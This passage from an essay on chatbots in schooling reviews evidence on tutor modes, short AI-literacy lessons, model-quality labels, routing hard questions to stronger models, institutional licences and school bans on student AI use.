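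Tutor modes mainly address the worry that correct answers will replace students' own thinking, and they still let students get help. But they don't improve the quality of the model. If Luna gets a problem wrong, its hints will lead the student towards a wrong answer, and the student may trust that answer more because they worked it out themselves.

The larger difficulty is getting students to use these modes. The typical student in the Khanmigo trial rarely used the tutor, even when making mistakes, and students can finish their homework sooner with an ordinary chat. Those who choose study mode were probably already trying to learn.

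### Teaching users

Puppart and Aru mainly tested whether a short lesson about AI would help. They randomly assigned students in their final year of school to read either a general description of ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The students then tried eight puzzles, each with a solution from ChatGPT. Half of the solutions were wrong.

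| Group | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description | 81% | 56% | 25 points |
| AI lesson | 63% | 49% | 14 points |

The drop in wrong solutions accepted could easily be due to chance, but the drop in right solutions accepted was statistically significant. The study had only 36 students, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The lesson was also very short and took only about three and a half minutes longer to read than the general description.

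The downside of this kind of suspicion grows as chatbots improve. Suppose ChatGPT got 95 of every 100 puzzles right and students behaved as they did in the experiment. For every 100 puzzles, the lesson would prevent fewer than one false belief but lead students to reject about 17 more correct solutions. Solving those puzzles themselves would at least give them some practice, but if they gave up, the lesson would do more harm than good.

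Other results on warnings conflict. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel (2023) in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, though the participants were university students. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with help from an AI that gradually got worse. Urging them to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to lower it.

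Advice about when to be careful may work better than general warnings. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions with Australian adults who had no university education. People who saw the animation rated their intention to use ChatGPT in riskier situations at 2.42 out of 5, compared with 3.12 for people who saw neither. Their intention to use it in lower-risk situations didn't change. This is the selective caution we would want, but the trial measured only intentions, so it doesn't show whether people went on to use ChatGPT differently.

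Longer teaching has shown some promise. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French students aged 13 to 15. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop where they practised predicting whether a question would get a useful answer, judging the reply and asking again. Two days later, all 116 solved six science problems with a chatbot. For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot. Half of these questions left out important details.

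After using one of the vague questions, students who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for those who hadn't. Workshop students also judged the chatbot's replies more accurately and scored 11.4 out of 20 on the problems, compared with 10.3 for the others. But school timetables determined who attended, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The replies were poor mainly because the questions were vague, and the workshop didn't teach students to check facts against other sources, so it may do little to help a student who asks a clear question and gets a confident but false answer.

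Practice probably explains part of the difference between these two studies. Reading that chatbots make mistakes only teaches people to be careful, while practice in judging replies gives them some idea of what to look for. Knowledge of the subject also helps. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, students with better programming skills relied on a chatbot's programming advice more appropriately. Spending two hours studying photosynthesis might protect a student from false claims about the topic better than spending two hours learning about AI.

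These lessons address unearned trust. They could help free users most, since free chatbots make more mistakes, but they don't improve the free model itself. They affect lost effort only if students who doubt an answer then work the problem out themselves. A blunt warning may also discourage the students who most need an explanation.

### Addressing unequal quality

The easiest way to help free users protect themselves is to tell them which model they have, but a name like "GPT-6 Luna" means nothing to most people. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* argues that benchmark scores also mean little to ordinary users, who need plain summaries of how well a system is likely to perform. A label might read: "This answer comes from our smaller model, which makes more mistakes on long calculations and obscure facts."

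Such a label can't help people tell right answers from wrong ones within a conversation, because it would be the same for both. But by naming the risky kinds of question, it could help people decide when to check an answer. In the earlier homework example, checking was worth the trouble with Luna but not with Sol. The label would stop helping once people stopped reading it, and companies would be tempted to turn it into an advertisement for the paid plan.

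Sending hard questions to a stronger model would help even users who ignore labels. In the earlier invented example, a student got 3.6 more wrong answers per 100 questions with Luna than with Sol, and 3.0 of those were on hard questions, which made up a fifth of the total. A router that recognised 70% of the hard questions and sent them to Sol would prevent 2.1 of the 3.6 extra wrong answers while using the larger model for only 14% of questions.

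ChatGPT's router was a version of this, but OpenAI withdrew it from the free plan after four months. Cost and free users' preference for the standard experience may have been among the reasons. *FairTutor*'s results suggest that a selective system needn't be very expensive. But a router also has to recognise hard questions, and a short question about a spinning top may look easy even when it is hard.

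Universities and governments can instead buy better access for everyone. In February 2025, California State University announced that it would provide ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for universities, to more than 460,000 students. Puppart and Aru note that Estonia and South Korea also planned to bring AI systems into public education. These schemes address the complaint that students' tools depend on what they can afford, and they give institutions some power to negotiate over models and settings.

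It is less clear that they improve learning. The AI tutor in the semester-long US course helped students with homework but had no detectable benefit on exams. In *StudentBench*, cheap models taught about as well as expensive ones, so a university that buys the best model for basic tutoring may be wasting money. The case for buying the best model is stronger for advanced students, whose questions are more likely to reveal differences between models.

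Giving everyone better models would improve both access and equality. But it wouldn't solve the problem of students putting in less effort, and could make it worse by making copying more tempting. A university that distributes a chatbot also lends it some authority, and students might reasonably assume that someone has already checked its explanations.

### Restricting use

Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026) reports that the two largest US school districts announced restrictions on student use of generative AI in September 2026. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

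The case for restrictions is strongest for young children. They are still learning the skills that a chatbot can perform for them, and they know too little to catch many of its mistakes. The calculator research supports this, since the exception to its reassuring results was a group of nine- and ten-year-olds. The Turkish trial is also evidence that unrestricted access to a chatbot can lower exam scores, though its students were in high school, where New York's ban doesn't apply. Bans are also simpler than most of the remedies above, because a teacher doesn't have to judge whether a nine-year-old is using a chatbot well.

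The main objection is that schools can't control what students do at home. In Gallup's survey of American college students, 53% said their school discouraged or prohibited AI, yet 57% of all students used it for coursework at least weekly. At least one student in ten therefore used it weekly despite their school's position. Children may be more likely than undergraduates to follow such rules.

A school ban could therefore prevent the better uses of AI and leave the worse ones. The gains in Sierra Leone and Nigeria came from teacher-guided sessions, which a ban would rule out, while students could still copy answers from ChatGPT at home. Schools would also find it harder to run workshops like the one in France, where students practised with a chatbot. Sal Khan's objection also applies, because richer families can replace whatever help the school removes.

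Restrictions address the worry about lost effort and, for children who comply, misplaced trust, but they also take away access to chatbots. They would reduce inequality between children with free models and children with paid ones during lessons, when nobody could use either, though they might increase it after school.

Schools could get much of the benefit of a ban by requiring supervised tests and first drafts written in class without AI. These would make students practise on their own and show teachers what the students can do. Teachers could still use a chatbot in lessons when they had a reason to. This approach would take more of their time than a ban and wouldn't stop students from copying homework, but students would gain less by copying if homework counted little toward their grades.

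New York's ban could also help show how chatbots affect learning, because it stops before high school. Researchers could compare how supervised test scores change for middle school students in New York and in similar cities without a ban, and use New York's high school students to check for other changes in the city that affected scores. They would also need to survey students anonymously about how much they use chatbots at home. Otherwise, if scores didn't change, researchers couldn't tell whether chatbots had been doing little harm or students had ignored the ban.
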